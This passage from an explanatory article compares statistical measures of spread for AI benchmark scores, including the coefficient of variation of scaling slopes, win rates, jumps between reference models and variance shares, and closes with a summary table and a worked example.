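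Their case for continuous measures also rests on a comparison that doesn't require a true zero. Scores rose more steadily with the continuous measure on most benchmarks, including HumanEval, where the figure for steadiness went from 0.79 to 0.98. Heineman and colleagues later replaced the single mean with the spread between different models, because developers need to know whether a benchmark can distinguish between models.

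### The spread of differences and slopes

Differences between scores have a true zero even when the scores do not, because a difference of zero means the two scores are equal, no matter where the scale starts. Slopes, which measure how much scores change as something else changes, also have a true zero. A CV of differences or slopes can therefore be meaningful on an interval scale.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, calculated one. They used results for more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran, and estimated how many points a model's score rises when its parameter count grows tenfold. They let this slope vary with the benchmark, the model's architecture, the contributor who submitted it, and how its makers had tuned it for use. Their CV is

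$$\mathrm{CV}_{\beta} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_S \sigma_S^2}}{|\beta|}$$

where β is the average slope and each σ²_S is the variance in slope from one of these sources or a combination of them. The result was 0.944, so the slopes vary by almost as much as their average. The paper also gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.12 and a reliability of 0.53 for the slope. These are the same finding in other forms, since the first is 1/CV² and the second is 1/(1 + CV²).

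Changing the zero or unit for all scores doesn't affect the 0.944, but the CV is still a problem because slopes can be negative. If the slopes follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, a CV of 0.944 implies that about one in seven is below zero, meaning that larger models do worse in those cases. If the average slope were closer to zero, the CV could be much larger even with the same spread. Pélabon and colleagues give the same warning about biological traits that can be positive or negative.

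The CV of 0.944 is also calculated from slopes pooled across six benchmarks, which treats a percentage point as meaning the same on each. Correcting for guessing would multiply the slopes of a four-option test by 4/3 but leave those of a test with open answers unchanged, which would change the CV. Differences between benchmarks account for 30% of the variance in slopes, so whether to make this correction could matter.

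Hardy and colleagues found a much steadier relation after estimating a general ability shared by all six benchmarks. Its slope had a reliability of 0.97, which corresponds to a CV of about 18%. They caution that the two reliabilities aren't directly interchangeable, because the 0.97 describes how much the slope changed when they repeated the estimate with different samples of test items. The low CV doesn't prove that size helps equally on every benchmark.

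### Other yardsticks

For ratings, spread can be expressed as a win rate, which doesn't depend on the publisher's choice of zero or point size. A 39-point lead, for example, means an expected 55.6% of votes. Averaged over pairs of the six leading companies' models on Arena in March 2026, the higher-rated model would win 55% of votes, compared with 58% for the six in the previous year's chart. Both figures depend on the voters, and the comparison between years is rough. Win rates also bunch up near 100%, so leads of 800 and 1,200 points give similar rates of 99.0% and 99.9%.

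The gap between two known models, such as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 used by Ho and colleagues, can serve as a unit for measuring spread on almost any scale. The standard deviations of their older and newer groups are 0.13 and 0.19 of that jump. To compare two benchmarks, one can divide the spread on each by the gap between the same two reference models on that benchmark, so that the result does not depend on either benchmark's zero or unit. Ho and colleagues concede that people's intuitions about such jumps are vague, and that it is hard to say what a model two jumps beyond today's could do. The method also fails when a test is too easy or too hard for both reference models, because the gap between them is then close to zero.

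The standard deviation of logarithms suits quantities with a true zero that vary by large factors, such as speed or cost. For the three models that produce 50, 100 and 400 tokens per second, it is 1.06 in either tokens per second or seconds per token. But very low values strongly affect it, and it can't be calculated if any value is zero. In Botta-Dukát's leaf data, measures based on logarithms were more sensitive to outliers than the ordinary CV.

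Shares of variance compare the sources of spread with one another. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies them to tests of sparse autoencoders, tools that split a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. For each test metric, it calculates

$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snapshot}}}$$

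The terms are the variance between designs of the tool, between training runs with different random seeds, and between moments within one run. The paper treats a between-design share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a metric can separate designs, and a share below 0.10 as consistent with no detectable signal. Two standard metrics had shares of 0.09 and 0.10, so most of their variation was noise. Changing a metric's zero or unit does not affect its share.

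That protection disappears when someone pools several benchmarks and moves the zero of only one. In the analysis by Hardy and colleagues, differences in average score between benchmarks account for 43% of the variance, and contributors account for 8.6%. Excluding the benchmark differences, which suits a comparison of models within benchmarks, raises the contributors' share to 15%. The shares also depend on how the models are grouped. In a simpler analysis, the contributors' share ranged from 13.8% to 15.8% as the groups became finer, but it stayed above the share for architecture.

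| Measure | Moving the zero | Changing the unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV | Changes it | No effect | Needs a true zero, and removes the effect of size only if spread grows in proportion to the mean |
| Standard deviation in the scale's own units | No effect | Changes it | Cannot compare scales with different units |
| Expected win rate | No effect | No effect if the formula changes to match | Depends on the judges, and bunches up near 100% |
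| Spread divided by a known jump | No effect | No effect | Depends on the reference models, and fails where they score alike |
| Spread divided by noise, both in points | No effect | No effect | Depends on which noise one counts and how long the test is |
| Standard deviation of logarithms | Changes it | No effect | Needs a true zero, and very low values dominate |
| Shares of variance | No effect if it moves for all scores | No effect if it changes for all scores | Depends on which models and benchmarks one includes and how one groups them |

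Only two of these measures, dividing by a known jump and dividing by noise, compare spread across separate benchmarks without relying on either zero. They can rank the benchmarks differently. Suppose the reference models are 40 points apart on test A and 10 points apart on test B. A group of new models has a standard deviation of 4 points on A and 2 on B, with noise of 0.5 points on A and 1 on B. Divided by the jump, the spread is 0.1 on A and 0.2 on B, so the group is twice as spread out on B. Divided by noise, the spread is 8 on A and 2 on B, so the group is four times as spread out on A. Dividing by the jump is useful for comparing the models' differences with past progress on each test, and dividing by noise is useful for choosing a test to tell the models apart.
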